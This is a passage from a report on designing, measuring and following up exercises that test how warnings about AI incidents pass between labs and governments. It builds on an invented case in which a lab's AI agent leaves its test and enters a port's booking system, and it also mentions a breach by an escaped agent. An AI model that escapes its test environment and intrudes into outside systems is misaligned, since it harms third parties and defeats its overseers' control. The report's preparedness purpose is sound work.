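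### The measures

| Measure | Definition | In a tabletop exercise | In a functional exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery rate | Critical facts that reach the intended recipient, divided by those that should have | Shows only whom players mean to tell | Yes |
| Action rate | Critical facts that lead to the expected action, divided by all critical facts | Shows only what players say they would do | Yes |
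| Delay at each step | Time from the end of one step to the end of the next | Players' estimates only | Yes |
| Accuracy after retelling | Share of a message's details that are still correct when the last person repeats them | Yes, if players brief each other from separate rooms | Yes |
| Unnecessary messages | Messages that give the recipient nothing they need, or nothing new | No | Yes |

A tabletop exercise can still measure what participants believe about the channel. If the facilitator asks everyone to write down who would call Norland, and four people give four different names, that is solid evidence that they disagree about who would make the call.

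In the port exercise there were 12 critical facts. Players sent nine of them, seven reached the right desk and four led to action.

| How far the fact got | Critical facts, and who needed them | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Led to the expected action | The agent entered the port's system (Norland). It left a file there (Norland). The isolation software has a fault (Birch). The faulty product also has an older name (clearinghouse). | 4 |
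| Reached the right desk, but nobody acted | When the agent entered (Norland). The agent has stopped (testing body). Which engineer can explain the logs (cyber agency). | 3 |
| Went to the wrong desk | Which other systems the agent contacted (cyber agency). A rumour about a hospital is false (Norland). | 2 |
| Nobody sent it | The port's deadline (Alder). Who else uses the isolation software (clearinghouse). A foreign service has also probed the port (Norland). | 3 |

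The delivery rate is 7/12, or 58%, and the action rate is 4/12, or 33%. Players sent 9 of the 12 facts (75%), 7 of those 9 reached the right desk (78%), and recipients acted on 4 of those 7 (57%). The largest proportional loss is at the last stage, and urging the labs to report more would not reduce it. With so few facts, though, one more action would have raised the 57% to 71%.

The action rate also includes actions that came too late. Norland's staff switched the port to paper and removed the file only after the bookings had opened. Without those two actions, the rate of timely action is 2/12, or 17%.

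The choice of what to count can change a result just as much in real drills. Kyaw and colleagues called a drill successful if staff masked the patient and isolated them in a separate room, however long it took, and 60% of the drills passed. Staff isolated the patient in 52 of the 73 drills and met the ten-minute target in 25, which is 48% of the patients they isolated but only 34% of all patients. The median time to isolation was 11 minutes, but this leaves out the 21 patients whom nobody isolated. An average delay for a lab's warnings would likewise leave out every warning that never arrived.

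To measure accuracy after retelling, evaluators can list the details in the first message and look for them in the last one. Suppose Alder's notice contains ten details, and Norland's briefing note repeats six correctly, omits three and gets one wrong, for an accuracy of 60%. Evaluators should report the error separately, because a minister might repeat it in public. Alder wrote that it had found no sign that the agent took personal data, but the note states that the agent took no data.

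Organisers have little research on which to base a pass mark. *Mass Casualty Incident Training in Immersive Virtual Reality* treats accurate, brief information as the standard for radio messages to a control centre, but notes a lack of studies measuring it. Organisers will have to set their own standard and keep it the same across exercises.

Unnecessary messages matter because the easiest way to raise the delivery rate is to copy everyone in on everything. The military exercise gives some reason to worry about that, although it could not establish the cause. Marusich (2016) reports laboratory work on command and control and concludes that such systems must present information in a way that respects the limits of human attention. The delivery rate and the number of unnecessary messages should therefore appear side by side, so that readers can see whether one has improved at the expense of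 the other.

### Sixty-two hours, and when the clock starts

The warning to Norland took 62 hours to reach an official who could order the port to switch to paper.

| Step | Hours taken | Finished |
|---|---|---|
| Alder decides that the event is serious | 14 | Monday 23:00 |
| Alder's lawyers review the notice | 20 | Tuesday 19:00 |
| Alder finds the right recipient and sends the notice | 9 | Wednesday 04:00 |
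| Norland's staff read it and judge its urgency | 11 | Wednesday 15:00 |
| They brief the official who can act | 8 | Wednesday 23:00 |

The warning took 62 hours from detection to arrive, which is within a 72-hour limit. But the harm could be stopped only in the first 24 hours, so the warning came 38 hours too late. Speeding up the lawyers would not have been enough, because even if the two longest steps had taken no time, the other three would still have taken 28 hours. At least three steps would have had to be faster, or some would have had to run at the same time. If someone at Alder had looked for the recipient while the lawyers were working, the total would have fallen to 53 hours.

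Whether Alder met its legal deadline depends on which event the deadline is counted from. A lab's reporting duty normally ends when it sends its notice, which Alder did 43 hours after detection. The table applies limits of 72 and 24 hours, which New York and California use for different kinds of report.

| Event that starts the clock | Hours until Alder sends its notice | 72-hour limit | 24-hour limit |
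|---|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the port's system | 91 | Missed | Missed |
| The engineer notices | 43 | Met | Missed |
| Alder decides that the event is serious | 29 | Met | Missed |
| The lawyers finish their review | 9 | Met | Met |

In every row, Alder's staff do the same things at the same times, and Norland is too late. If the clock starts only once a lab decides that an event is serious, an extra week spent deciding is not counted as delay. Evaluators should log all four events and let the lawyers work out afterwards which one starts the clock under each law. Players should also write down, during play, when they think the clock started. If the duty lawyer and the security lead disagree, they may miss a real deadline even though both are working hard to meet it.

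### Evaluator guides and the four ratings

Evaluators need to know what to look for before the exercise starts. In the US programme, each evaluator gets a guide with the objective, the performance target, the tasks to watch and space for notes. A target consists of a task, its scale and a time limit. For Alder, it might be "within 24 hours of noticing that an agent has left its test, warn a duty officer in every affected country".

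HSEEP's *Developing Exercise Evaluation Guides* (2013) explains how to draft an evaluation guide. The drafters search plans, laws and earlier after-action reports for targets and tasks, quantify the targets, and record the source of each so that an evaluator can check it. They also adapt the tasks to the format, because players in a tabletop exercise only describe them. They then give the guide to the scenario writers, whose injects must give players a reason to carry out each task.

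After play, the evaluator gives each target one of four ratings, which HSEEP's *Exercise Evaluation Guide* (2013) defines. The examples are invented.

| Rating | Did players achieve the objective? | What else the rating means | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, performed without challenges | Yes | They followed plans and laws, added no health or safety risk and did not disrupt other work | Birch hears of the fault through the clearinghouse before its test |
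| S, performed with some challenges | Yes | The same, but evaluators saw ways to do it better | Birch hears in time, after the clearinghouse tries three old numbers |
| M, performed with major challenges | Yes | They disrupted other work, added a health or safety risk, or broke a plan, rule or law | Birch hears in time because a friend at Alder broke a confidentiality rule |
| U, unable to be performed | No | | Norland hears 38 hours too late |

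Players rated M still achieved the objective, but caused trouble in doing so. Only a U means that they didn't achieve it. Ratings also depend heavily on the objective, so anyone reading a table of them should read the objectives first. Alder's performance could earn a P if the objective is to send a notice within 72 hours of detection, but the same performance earns a U if the objective is to warn Norland while the port can still switch to paper.

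The programme's guides are weak for testing a channel between organisations, because each organisation writes its own targets from its own plans, and HSEEP describes the results as not transferable to any other organisation. Suppose Alder's plan allows 48 hours to send a notice and Norland's allows 24 hours to brief an official. Alder took 43 hours and Norland took 19, so both met their targets, but the port still opened its bookings on an unsafe system. Both organisations have to accept at least one target that covers the whole route from the engineer to the official.

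In autumn 2026, Kathy Hsu proposed something similar for cyber defence in FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?* She wants agencies and infrastructure operators to hold joint exercises and agree beforehand on the criteria for success. One team may count an alert as a success, she notes, while another expects someone to investigate and contain the threat. She would record how long decisions took, whether information reached someone with the authority to act, and whether the partner could use the evidence it received. The FBI, she notes, wants to cut the time between detecting a threat and notifying partners from days to hours, and from hours to minutes. Her criteria would also cover what happens after partners are notified, which the FBI's target does not.

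Hsu has a commercial interest in the security testing her FedScoop article recommends. Her *What Adversarial Exposure Validation (AEV) Means for Federal Cybersecurity* (2026) identifies her as head of federal business at AttackIQ, which sells that kind of testing. The case for agreeing on criteria is sound regardless and doesn't require anyone to buy a product, but her case for the testing needs more independent support.

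*Train as you fight* (2026), a CyberScoop commentary by Ian West and Keith Gologorsky, argues that leaders should test the same skills in comparable exercises over time. In its hypothetical example, an analyst gets half of a technical task right in four hours, and 24 days later gets three quarters of a similar one right in three hours. West and Gologorsky also report that exercises showed their own documented reporting process had left people out. They draw on their own experience to advocate training they already believe in, and their example covers one analyst's skill, which is easier to score than the handling of a warning that passes through five offices.

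Public health already applies a common criterion across many organisations. The World Health Organization's Western Pacific office has run a simulation every year since 2008 to test whether national contact points report a health emergency to it in time, according to *Exercise Crystal* (2025). Five countries and areas met the time limit in the first year and 26 did in 2018, according to WHO's *Exercise Crystal* (2018). The number that meet the limit can rise simply because more countries take part, so the share of participants that meet it is a safer measure. A common yearly test of whether each lab and agency answers in time would be cheap and would show which of them needed help.

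### Tracing a failure to its cause

The measures show where a fact stopped being passed on. To find out why, an evaluator goes through the log with the last person who had it and asks what they knew and were allowed to do at the time.

| Cause | What to ask | What an evaluator might find in the port exercise |
|---|---|---|
| No duty | Whose job was it to pass this on? | Nobody in Norland had the task of telling a foreign lab about the port's deadline |
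| No authority | Were you allowed to send it, and who could have allowed it? | The maker of the isolation software may not name its customers |
| No contact | Whom did you try, and where did you get the address? | Alder sent its list of contacted systems to the cyber agency's press office |
| No secure means | How could you have sent it? | The cyber agency had permission to warn Norland about the foreign service, but no approved link to the duty officer |
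| No understanding | What did you think it meant, and who else might need it? | Norland's officer knew when the agent entered but did not see that later bookings needed checking |

Participants' explanations for not sharing information need to be checked against the written rules. An official may sincerely say "I wasn't allowed to" when the rules did allow it. In that case the official didn't understand the rules, and adding a new one probably wouldn't help.

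The person who caused a delay may also be responding reasonably to a fault somewhere else. Alder's lawyers took 20 hours because nobody had told them the port's deadline and they believed they had until the end of the week. Only Norland knew the deadline, and Alder had not called Norland because the lawyers had not finished their review. The better finding is that Alder's playbook provides no way to ask a foreign agency, before the legal review is over, how soon it would need to know. An evaluator who stopped at the first explanation would instead blame the lawyers for being slow.

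Players tend to attribute problems to causes that are easy to see. After a statewide exercise in California in 2010, Hunter, Yang and colleagues (2012), in *Integrating a framework for conducting public health systems research*, surveyed health departments, ambulance agencies and hospitals about their problems in sharing information. About 56% of the comments concerned complete or partial failures of communications equipment or systems, above all an online system for reporting hospitals' status. Staff had to use radios, fax machines or runners instead. These failures were real, but a survey will probably undercount missing duties and missing contacts, because a hospital that never received a message may not know that there was one.

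Misunderstandings are hard for players to report too, because each side thinks its own words are clear. *Information sharing in interteam responses to disaster* found that agencies shared information more slowly when they used their own jargon or were not concise, and that explaining why they wanted something helped. An evaluator can check the exercise log for jargon, wordy messages and requests that give no reason. An engineer may leave "please send the logs" in a queue for hours, but is more likely to answer quickly if the request adds "because we must decide by nine whether to close the port".

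### The debrief straight after play

The hotwash is the evaluators' best chance to learn what players were thinking, since logs don't show the calls players decided not to make. It is a poor source for times and sequences. People misremember when things happened, and players who have just spent four days on a crisis may talk mostly about its last few hours.

Hindsight is a bigger problem, because once Alder's engineers know that the agent reached the port, the line on page 9 of the log looks like an obvious clue, and they may say they were suspicious all along. Group discussion also distorts people's accounts. If the head of security speaks first and calls the response quick, the night-shift analyst who waited five hours for a reply is unlikely to disagree. Officials and lab staff who expect to work together again may be too polite to mention each other's mistakes.

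The order of the debrief can reduce all of these problems. Before anyone reveals the plot, each player completes a last belief check and writes down, alone, the moment when they most needed something they didn't have. The facilitator then invites the most junior people to speak first, and keeps the log on a screen so that the group can check disputed times instead of arguing about them. The control group explains what really happened only after this discussion. The programme also calls for the controllers and evaluators to meet without the players. If a controller admits there to having given the duty lawyer a hint on Monday night, the evaluators can mark that step in the log as assisted.

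## How far an exercise result can be trusted

The port exercise is good evidence that Alder's playbook provides no way to ask a foreign agency about a deadline, because anyone can check the playbook. If the warning had instead reached Norland after 20 hours, in time to protect the port, the organisers might have announced that the channel works. That is a much bolder claim, because it covers other nights, other duty officers and other kinds of incident, and no document could confirm it.

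A failure needs to occur only once in an exercise to show that it is possible. If a warning sits unread in a mailbox, the same could happen in a real emergency, and the staff rota will usually show why. If the warning is read and passed on, that one success shows only that the channel can work under similar conditions.

Exercises sometimes produce failures that would not happen in reality, and the unanswered reports in Cyber Storm IX may be an example. Before anyone pays to fix a failure, evaluators should check that its cause also exists outside the exercise, which usually takes a phone call or a look at a contract. Confirming that a success would hold in reality would take a real crisis, or at least many more exercises.

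### Whether exercises improve real responses

Most of the research on this question comes from public health. Skryabina, Reedy and colleagues (2017), in *What is the Value of Health Emergency Preparedness Exercises?*, reviewed 86 studies, about three-quarters of them from the United States. Participants knew more about their plans afterwards and felt more confident. Organisations most often reported finding gaps in their plans or procedures. Only a few studies covered long-term effects on people's work or on real emergencies, so the review could not establish whether the gains last or lead to a better response. The 2025 rapid review, *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, drew partly on the same 86 studies, so the two reviews are not independent.

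One of the few comparisons between people who had and had not taken part in an exercise comes from Manchester. In March 2017, the city's health services held a tabletop exercise for 108 staff, mostly commanders. A week later they held an operational exercise about a suicide bombing and shooting at the airport. On 22 May, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena. Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, surveyed healthcare staff who had responded to that year's terrorist attacks in Britain. They received 86 replies, 79 of them from people who had responded in Manchester, and interviewed 21 of those people. Staff who had taken part in an exercise felt better prepared than those who had not, and they particularly valued having practised recently.

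The paper calls this "strong objective evidence", which goes too far. It relied mainly on the staff's own opinions of their training, equipment, roles and performance, collected between about three and seven months after the attack. Staff were not randomly assigned to the exercises, and the commanders who attended might have felt better prepared anyway. Staff who had taken part also helped colleagues who had not, so the comparison group probably benefited too, which would make the exercises look less effective than they were. Above all, the attack closely resembled what Manchester had just rehearsed, and a lab cannot count on a real crisis matching its exercise so closely.

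Researchers often judge exercises by self-ratings because real disasters are rare and hard to compare. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* reports on tabletop exercises in four countries. In the Cook Islands and Mongolia, more than 85% of participants agreed that they were better prepared for a future emergency, but this does not show that they were. *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*, a 2014 review, reports that countries in Asia and the Middle East credited joint exercises with improving their response to the 2009 influenza pandemic, but this is also their own judgement.

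Participants in the exercises covered by the 2014 review gave the exercises their lowest ratings for identifying key gaps. These ratings seem to be evidence that exercises are not good at finding failures, and some exercises probably do miss important ones. But participants may not know which messages failed to reach the right people, so evaluators should compare the ratings with the message log.

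Labs could produce better evidence with fairly little effort. A lab with six night shifts could pick three at random to do an exercise, then send all six the same unannounced test message a month later. The result would be rough with so few shifts, but it would compare what people did in shifts randomly assigned to practise or not.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

The best-known dispute over a steered result concerns a US military experiment that Congress had required. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* describes more than 13,500 military personnel at 25 locations, using both live and computer-simulated forces. The command wanted to assess a way of fighting it called "rapid decisive operations". In the scenario, set in 2007, a US force called Blue faced a rogue commander of a regional power called Red. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, played the Red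 commander.

Van Riper decided that Blue was about to attack and struck first, sinking much of its fleet in the simulation. The control group then put most of the ships back. In a declassified report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), he wrote that a naval expert had counted major warships and four amphibious ships among the losses. The control group counted only four ships destroyed, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. According to Van Riper, the control group based its count on the fewest ships Blue needed to carry on.

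Van Riper also complained that the control group stopped Red from interfering with the arrival of Blue's forces before play began. He said it repeatedly changed the rules for night operations, and that one version allowed Blue to start fighting but not Red. By his account, from 29 July the exercise director gave orders directly to Van Riper's staff, and the control group increasingly scripted the battles. At one point it told Red to surrender two of four islands because Blue lacked the forces to attack all four. Van Riper concluded that Blue no longer faced an enemy who "could win", and he doubted that any scripted event could help assess the command's ideas.

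At a press briefing in September 2002, General William Kernan, who led Joint Forces Command, agreed that Red had sunk the fleet but blamed an accident of the simulation (Department of Defense, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, 2002). The live ships had to stay in training lanes near the coast, and the computer placed the simulated fleet beside them, much closer to the enemy than the Navy would have gone. The staff had also switched off the ships' simulated defences, which had been firing at civilian traffic.

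Kernan also gave practical reasons for the later restrictions. The transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours, so the troops could not wait for a simulated chemical attack to clear. He said Van Riper had judged an experiment as if it were an exercise, though he accepted that much of the criticism was valid from Van Riper's position. He denied that anyone had decided the results in advance. His denial has some support, because only two of the four main concepts went forward for approval. He said the other two needed more work.

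Both men could be right about much of this. If the computer put the ships in the wrong place and the staff had turned off the ships' defences, the sinking is poor evidence that a real fleet would have been lost. But Blue's later successes are no more reliable as evidence, since Red could not respond freely. Restarting the exercise was reasonable with thousands of troops waiting, but it would be a mistake to treat what happened afterwards as a test that Blue had passed.

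A channel exercise could go the same way without any dishonesty. Suppose Alder's executives have a flight at five, the lawyers are still reviewing the notice at three, and the lab's sponsor asks the control group to assume approval so that everyone can practise with Norland. The evaluators should record the failure, as with any contingency inject, and treat the rest as a separate run that began with approval already given. The sponsor and the organisers should agree before play when the control group may overrule events, and an evaluator from outside the sponsoring organisation should keep a list of interventions. Van Riper's report is a useful model for that list because he judged how much each restriction affected the assessment. He thought an unexpected coalition of Blue's allies mattered little and the scripting mattered a great deal.

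### Warned players, free decisions and familiar crises

Even an unannounced exercise may not surprise everyone. The hospitals in the 2026 bird flu drills had agreed to take part. Once they had a date for a drill, their coordinators received a page of information about the disease and encouragement to train staff. Kyaw and colleagues acknowledge that some staff may have found out about a drill beforehand or recognised it during the exercise. The 60% success rate may therefore be higher than it would have been with real patients. Organisers can reduce this problem by announcing only that a test will come within the next three months. Afterwards, they should ask each player when they first suspected an exercise and report separately the results of those who guessed.

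Players also make decisions they would avoid if the consequences were real. During Millennium Challenge, Blue's press staff shut two unsympathetic reporters out of future briefings. Van Riper thought doing this in reality would have caused outrage across the Arab world, but in the exercise it had almost no consequences for Blue. A lab's lawyer might similarly approve an invented notice in an hour because no regulator will read it. The best check is to compare the exercise with the lab's own records. If the last three real notices took a week to approve, an hour in the exercise is not a good forecast. Organisers can also ask the lawyer to sign a full draft that the general counsel will review later, which at least puts the lawyer's professional reputation at risk.

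The players may differ from the people who will be on duty in a real crisis. RAND's Robot Insurgency runs had between one and 11 government players. The organisers of the 2026 drills did not know how many facilities had received an invitation, so nobody knows what share declined. Hospitals that doubted their own procedures may have been less willing to join, and the same could be true of labs. Organisers should pick a shift at random from the rota and publish how many organisations declined.

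People also tend to prepare for the last crisis. In 2026, staff asked the actors about recent travel in 80% of drills, but at triage they asked about contact with sick or dead animals in only 10%. Travel had mattered in several recent outbreaks, but the fictional patient had caught bird flu from a duck in Central Park. *Assessment of Hospital Emergency Department Response to Potentially Infectious Diseases* (Foote, Styles and Quinn, 2017) reports on an earlier series that used measles and Middle East respiratory syndrome, with patients who had travelled. In that series, New York City's emergency departments masked and isolated the patient in 78% of 95 drills, compared with 55% of 42 emergency department drills in 2026. The later series also covered other places, so the unfamiliar scenario may not explain the whole difference.

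After the Medicare breach, many planners will write scenarios in which an agent escapes and enters a foreign website. A lab that does well in one should next face an event that lacks something its procedure relies on, such as a victim. For example, an outside researcher might email to say that the lab's public model gives dangerous help with chemistry. Staff would then have no intruder to trace and no damaged system to help them decide whom to tell.

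### Wargames as experiments, and the number of runs

Researchers who want a wargame to support a general claim run it many times and randomly vary the conditions. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) put 214 national security experts into 48 teams that advised the US president in a fictional crisis near Taiwan. They randomized whether each team heard that a new AI weapon was accurate and whether its crew was well trained. Later, they also randomized whether China wanted to escalate. Only China's attitude had a measurable effect on the teams' choices. A single game could not have shown this, because its outcome might have depended on who was playing.

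A channel exercise can use the same method. Suppose 12 night shifts receive the same test, and six of them, chosen at random, have a playbook that includes the agency's telephone number. Five of those six deliver the warning in time, compared with two of the other six. This is weak evidence that including the number helps, because a gap at least this large would appear about 24% of the time even if the number made no difference. With 24 shifts in each group and the same proportions, it would appear less than 0.2% of the time. Organisers with only a few shifts should therefore test changes they expect to have a very large effect.

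Having few runs is an even greater problem for an organiser who wants to show that a channel is reliable. If a failure appears in 30% of runs, a single run has a 70% chance of missing it. The chance that every run misses it falls to 24% with four independent runs (0.7⁴) and about 6% with eight (0.7⁸).

The true failure rate is usually unknown, but a series of runs without a failure puts an upper bound on it. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate p at which n runs in a row without a failure would have a 5% chance of happening, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

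| Independent runs, all clean | Chance of missing a failure that occurs in 30% of runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 95% |
| 4 | 24% | 53% |
| 8 | 6% | 31% |
| 10 | 3% | 26% |
| 29 | Less than 0.01% | 10% |
| 59 | Less than 0.01% | 5% |

A channel that has passed one exercise could still fail most of the time. Even after ten clean runs, it could fail in about one crisis out of four. A single failure is also weak evidence of how often the channel fails, but an organiser can fix the cause without knowing the rate, for example by putting someone in charge of an unread mailbox.

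The table's figures are correct only if the runs are independent, and they seldom are. Suppose the 30% failure rate arises because three in ten duty officers have never seen the playbook. Eight runs with the same randomly chosen officer then have a 70% chance of missing the problem, the same as a single run. Dividing the eight runs between two officers lowers that chance to 49%, using four officers lowers it to 24%, and using a different officer for each run lowers it to 6%. Repeated runs also share a scenario, a control group and often a room, and players who remember the last run do better in the next.

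The hospital drills were spread across many sites, with 95 drills in 49 emergency departments in the 2016 series and 73 drills at 69 facilities in the 2026 series. There are too few frontier labs to do the same. Five have agreements with CAISI, so nobody will get 59 independent runs of a full crisis. If organisers send every duty desk a simple test message each week, they would soon have a decent estimate of how often someone answers, but they would learn little about whether that person can handle an ambiguous incident.

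### AI players as a source of extra runs

Exercises would cost almost nothing to repeat if software played all the roles. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) points out that planners can run many more simulations with language models than with people alone. The CIA and In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, have worked with one such system, called Snow Globe. Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues write in *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025) that it can play characters, invent injects, judge the outcome and run whole games repeatedly without people. In-Q-Tel has used it for a scenario about responding to an AI incident.

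Brennan and colleagues mostly report results on AI assistants for human players. In an April 2025 game, six people worked with assistants and rated the experience 4.25 out of 5 on average. Three-quarters of those who answered said the assistants had helped them or their team reach their goals. Six answers can't produce exactly three-quarters, so probably only four people answered. The article does not compare automated games with the same games played by people.

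Brennan and colleagues acknowledge some weaknesses. In an early trial, assistants tailored to individual players behaved surprisingly alike. A small model, Mistral 7B, often favoured diplomacy even when this did not fit its assigned character. Larger models often stayed in character better.

Research that compares models with people gives reasons for caution. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same briefings and options as graduate students in four crisis simulations. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round, depending on the model, and 16% to 33% in the second. Players chose from three to six options, so random choices would have matched the students about 17% to 33% of the time, and second-round agreement was hardly better than guessing. But only one group of students played each country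 or organisation, so some of the gap may be ordinary disagreement among people. The study cannot show how often two groups of students would have agreed.

Models can also react to a deadline in ways that are hard to predict. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play 21 nuclear crisis games against each other, and no model ever gave in or withdrew. Claude Sonnet 4 won every game without a deadline but only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2's win rate rose from zero to three-quarters. Since almost every test of a warning channel involves a deadline, the choice of model could decide the result. Payne considers such simulations powerful, but only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning.

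Organisers also cannot apply one standard correction for the models' bias, because its direction varies between studies. The models in Solopova and colleagues' study mostly justified their choices by citing stability and cooperation, while Payne's models readily threatened nuclear attack.

When an exercise is meant to find failures, the lack of variety among AI players is probably a greater problem than their average behaviour. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 studies that used language models to simulate people. Fewer than half checked whether the models' behaviour varied as much as people's, and most of those found that it varied less. In a number-guessing game, GPT-4 favoured the same popular answers as people but gave the unusual ones much less often. Lamparth and colleagues found that describing simulated players as pacifists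 or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the outcome, and that the players' discussions had a "farcical harmony".

A warning often fails because of one unusual person, such as a lawyer who wants another day or an officer who takes a serious message for a joke. A thousand games in which every lawyer is reasonable may never include that failure. As with a thousand runs using the same duty officer, the upper bound from the formula would be badly misleading. *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026) recommends including people in research on varied behaviour or rare outcomes, even though its agents closely reproduced the main effects in human experiments, with a correlation of 0.915.

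The most relevant evidence for a channel exercise comes from tests in which facts are scattered among the players. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces 65 tasks in which all players share some facts that point to a wrong answer, and each player also holds a fact that the others need. In one task, a group must choose where to send evacuees. One player knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Across 15 models, groups of AI agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single agent that had all the facts.

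People have the same difficulty, but to a lesser degree. On three of the tasks, human groups were right 38.5% of the time after discussion, and people who had all the facts were right 60.4% of the time. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 23.3% and 73.3%. The model was better than people at reasoning from complete information but worse at collecting it from others. An exercise played by models like this would probably make each desk look too competent and the links between desks look too weak, and the two errors might not cancel out.

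Those models are now old, and current ones may share facts much better. *Consilience*, from August 2026, still describes existing methods as only partial solutions. But better performance would not necessarily make models better substitutes for people. If a new model almost always asked the right question, it would not reproduce the mistakes that a tired duty officer makes. In Lamparth and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 matched the human teams' frequency on 16 of 21 actions, while the more capable GPT-4o matched it on only nine.

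AI-played runs are more useful for preparing an exercise than for replacing it. Planners can run a scenario overnight to find injects that contradict each other or reveal the plot, and to collect possible failures to check against the real playbook and rota. If one run in 500 ends with Alder writing to a closed mailbox, someone can check within minutes whether the mailbox is really closed, so it does not matter that the failure came from a model. If all 500 runs succeed, the planners have learned very little about the people on duty.

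A lab that already uses AI agents to screen its test logs should have those same agents do the screening in the exercise. The exercise would then test part of the real channel, and repeating the screening with different logs would show how often the agents miss a warning before any person has a chance to see it.

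## Turning findings into changes and testing again

In the invented port exercise, Alder's lawyers approved the warning at 19:00 on Tuesday, and the staff then spent nine hours finding an office in Norland that could receive it. Somebody has to change whatever caused that delay, not just record it in an after-action report, and then test whether the change works. Official reviews in Britain and the United States show that governments often stop well before they test a change.

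### Nine hours, from finding to retest

The table follows the nine hours from the finding to a second test, alongside a vaguer version that would be easier to agree on. All details are invented.

| Stage | Vague version | Testable version |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Communication with Norland was slow | Alder took nine hours to find an office in Norland that could receive its warning |
| Evidence | Several players complained about it in the hotwash | The message log shows four calls and three emails to the wrong offices |
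| Cause | Poor coordination | Norland has no number for urgent warnings from abroad, and Alder's playbook has no foreign contacts |
| Corrective action | Improve communication | Norland gives the task to a desk that already works at night, and Alder adds the desk's number to its playbook |
| Owner | All participants | Norland's head of incident response for the desk, and Alder's security lead for the playbook |
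| Deadline | As soon as possible | 31 January for the desk, and 7 February for the playbook |
| Proof of completion | The participants have discussed the issue | The desk's February rota, the new playbook page, and a monthly unannounced call that someone answers within 15 minutes |
| Retest | None | In June, a different shift at Alder has to deliver a different warning, using only the playbook |

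Everyone can accept a recommendation to "improve communication", because it requires no specific action and nobody can later prove that it didn't happen. A testable version is harder to agree on, since Norland has to give an existing office a new task and have it take calls at night from people it doesn't know.

The action also has to match the cause. If Alder's playbook had included the right number but the analyst had not looked there, a new desk in Norland would not have helped. Alder would have needed to train its staff or put the number somewhere easier to find.

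Neither organisation can repair this fault alone, so the plan has two owners, and each needs enough authority and money to finish the job. Covering one post around the clock takes about five full-time staff (168 hours a week divided by 35), so the plan uses a desk that is already staffed at night. GAO's *Emergency Preparedness* (2014), from the audit office of the US Congress, reports that a federal plan for responding to a nuclear device later listed the staff, equipment and funding each project needed. Without that information, an improvement plan may assign work that nobody has the resources to do.

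The monthly call needs rules as well. The caller should choose the hour at random and count voicemail as a failure. The duty officer should have to repeat the main facts of a short test message and say whom they would tell next. Otherwise the desk could pass by answering quickly, even if the officer didn't understand the message.

Even a year of monthly calls without a failure is only modest evidence that the desk is reliable. After 12 successes in a row, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is still 22%. If the calls were weekly, 52 straight successes would lower that bound to just under 6%.

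Finding the recipient in 15 minutes would still have left a delay of about 53 hours, far too long for the port. Calling earlier would help more. If Alder rings the desk at 23:00 on Monday, when it first decides that the event is serious, the duty officer can mention the 09:00 deadline before the lawyers begin their review. This works only if the lawyers have agreed beforehand that staff may make such a call.

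The rota and the monthly call prove that the desk exists, but only a retest can show that Alder's night staff will find the number and use it under pressure. *FEMA's Management of Corrective Actions and Lessons Learned from National-Level Exercises* (2012), a review by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, recommends validating completed actions through exercises or actual events. A real incident can therefore serve as the retest if somebody keeps a log of it.

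### Remedies that need a partner, a government or a legislature

An owner can only be responsible for a change they have the power to make, so planners should check who can make each change before setting a deadline.

| What failed | Remedy | Who can make the change | A simple test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knew whom to call | A contact list and a duty roster | Each organisation, for its own desks | An unannounced call at night |
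| Staff disagreed about whether to report an event | A written internal threshold with examples | Each organisation, although only lawmakers or regulators can change a legal threshold | Six people separately sort the same ten invented events |
| A lawyer took hours to approve a routine warning | Standing permission to share certain kinds of information | The organisation's senior lawyer, within existing law | A night shift asks for approval of an invented warning |
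| Officials had secret information that the lab needed | Clearances for a few lab staff, or a procedure for writing unclassified versions | The government | Officials prepare a shareable version of an invented secret |
| The recipient misread the message | A template that begins with the danger and the deadline | Each organisation, preferably with its usual recipients | An unbriefed official explains what the message means |
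| Two organisations kept misunderstanding each other | A liaison officer from one at the other's desk | The two organisations together | They handle a warning on the liaison officer's day off |
| A supplier could not name the customers at risk | A contract clause that allows disclosure in an emergency | The supplier and its customers | The supplier's lawyer applies the clause to an invented case |
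| Sharing would break the law or lose legal protection | A change in the law | A legislature | Lawyers apply the draft text to the events of the exercise |

A new organisation can write a roster, an internal threshold and a message template in its first month without asking anyone's permission. Liaison staff and contract clauses need a willing partner. Security clearances depend on the government and can take months, so a lab should nominate people well before it needs them.

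Changing the law is the slowest remedy, but officials can draft the text in advance. Britain's Exercise Cygnus, a 2016 influenza exercise, showed that the government should consider relaxing some laws during a severe pandemic. Officials then drafted a Pandemic Influenza Bill. Parliament had not passed it before the Covid-19 pandemic, but it became the initial basis of the Coronavirus Act 2020, according to a government analysis published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023).

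Chatham House, a London policy institute, recommends similar preparations for AI crises, including draft agreements between states and emergency powers that take effect under predefined conditions. It wants courts and public scrutiny to limit those powers. As an example, it cites the US-led draft on phasing down hydrofluorocarbons (a group of greenhouse gases), which existed years before countries adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016.

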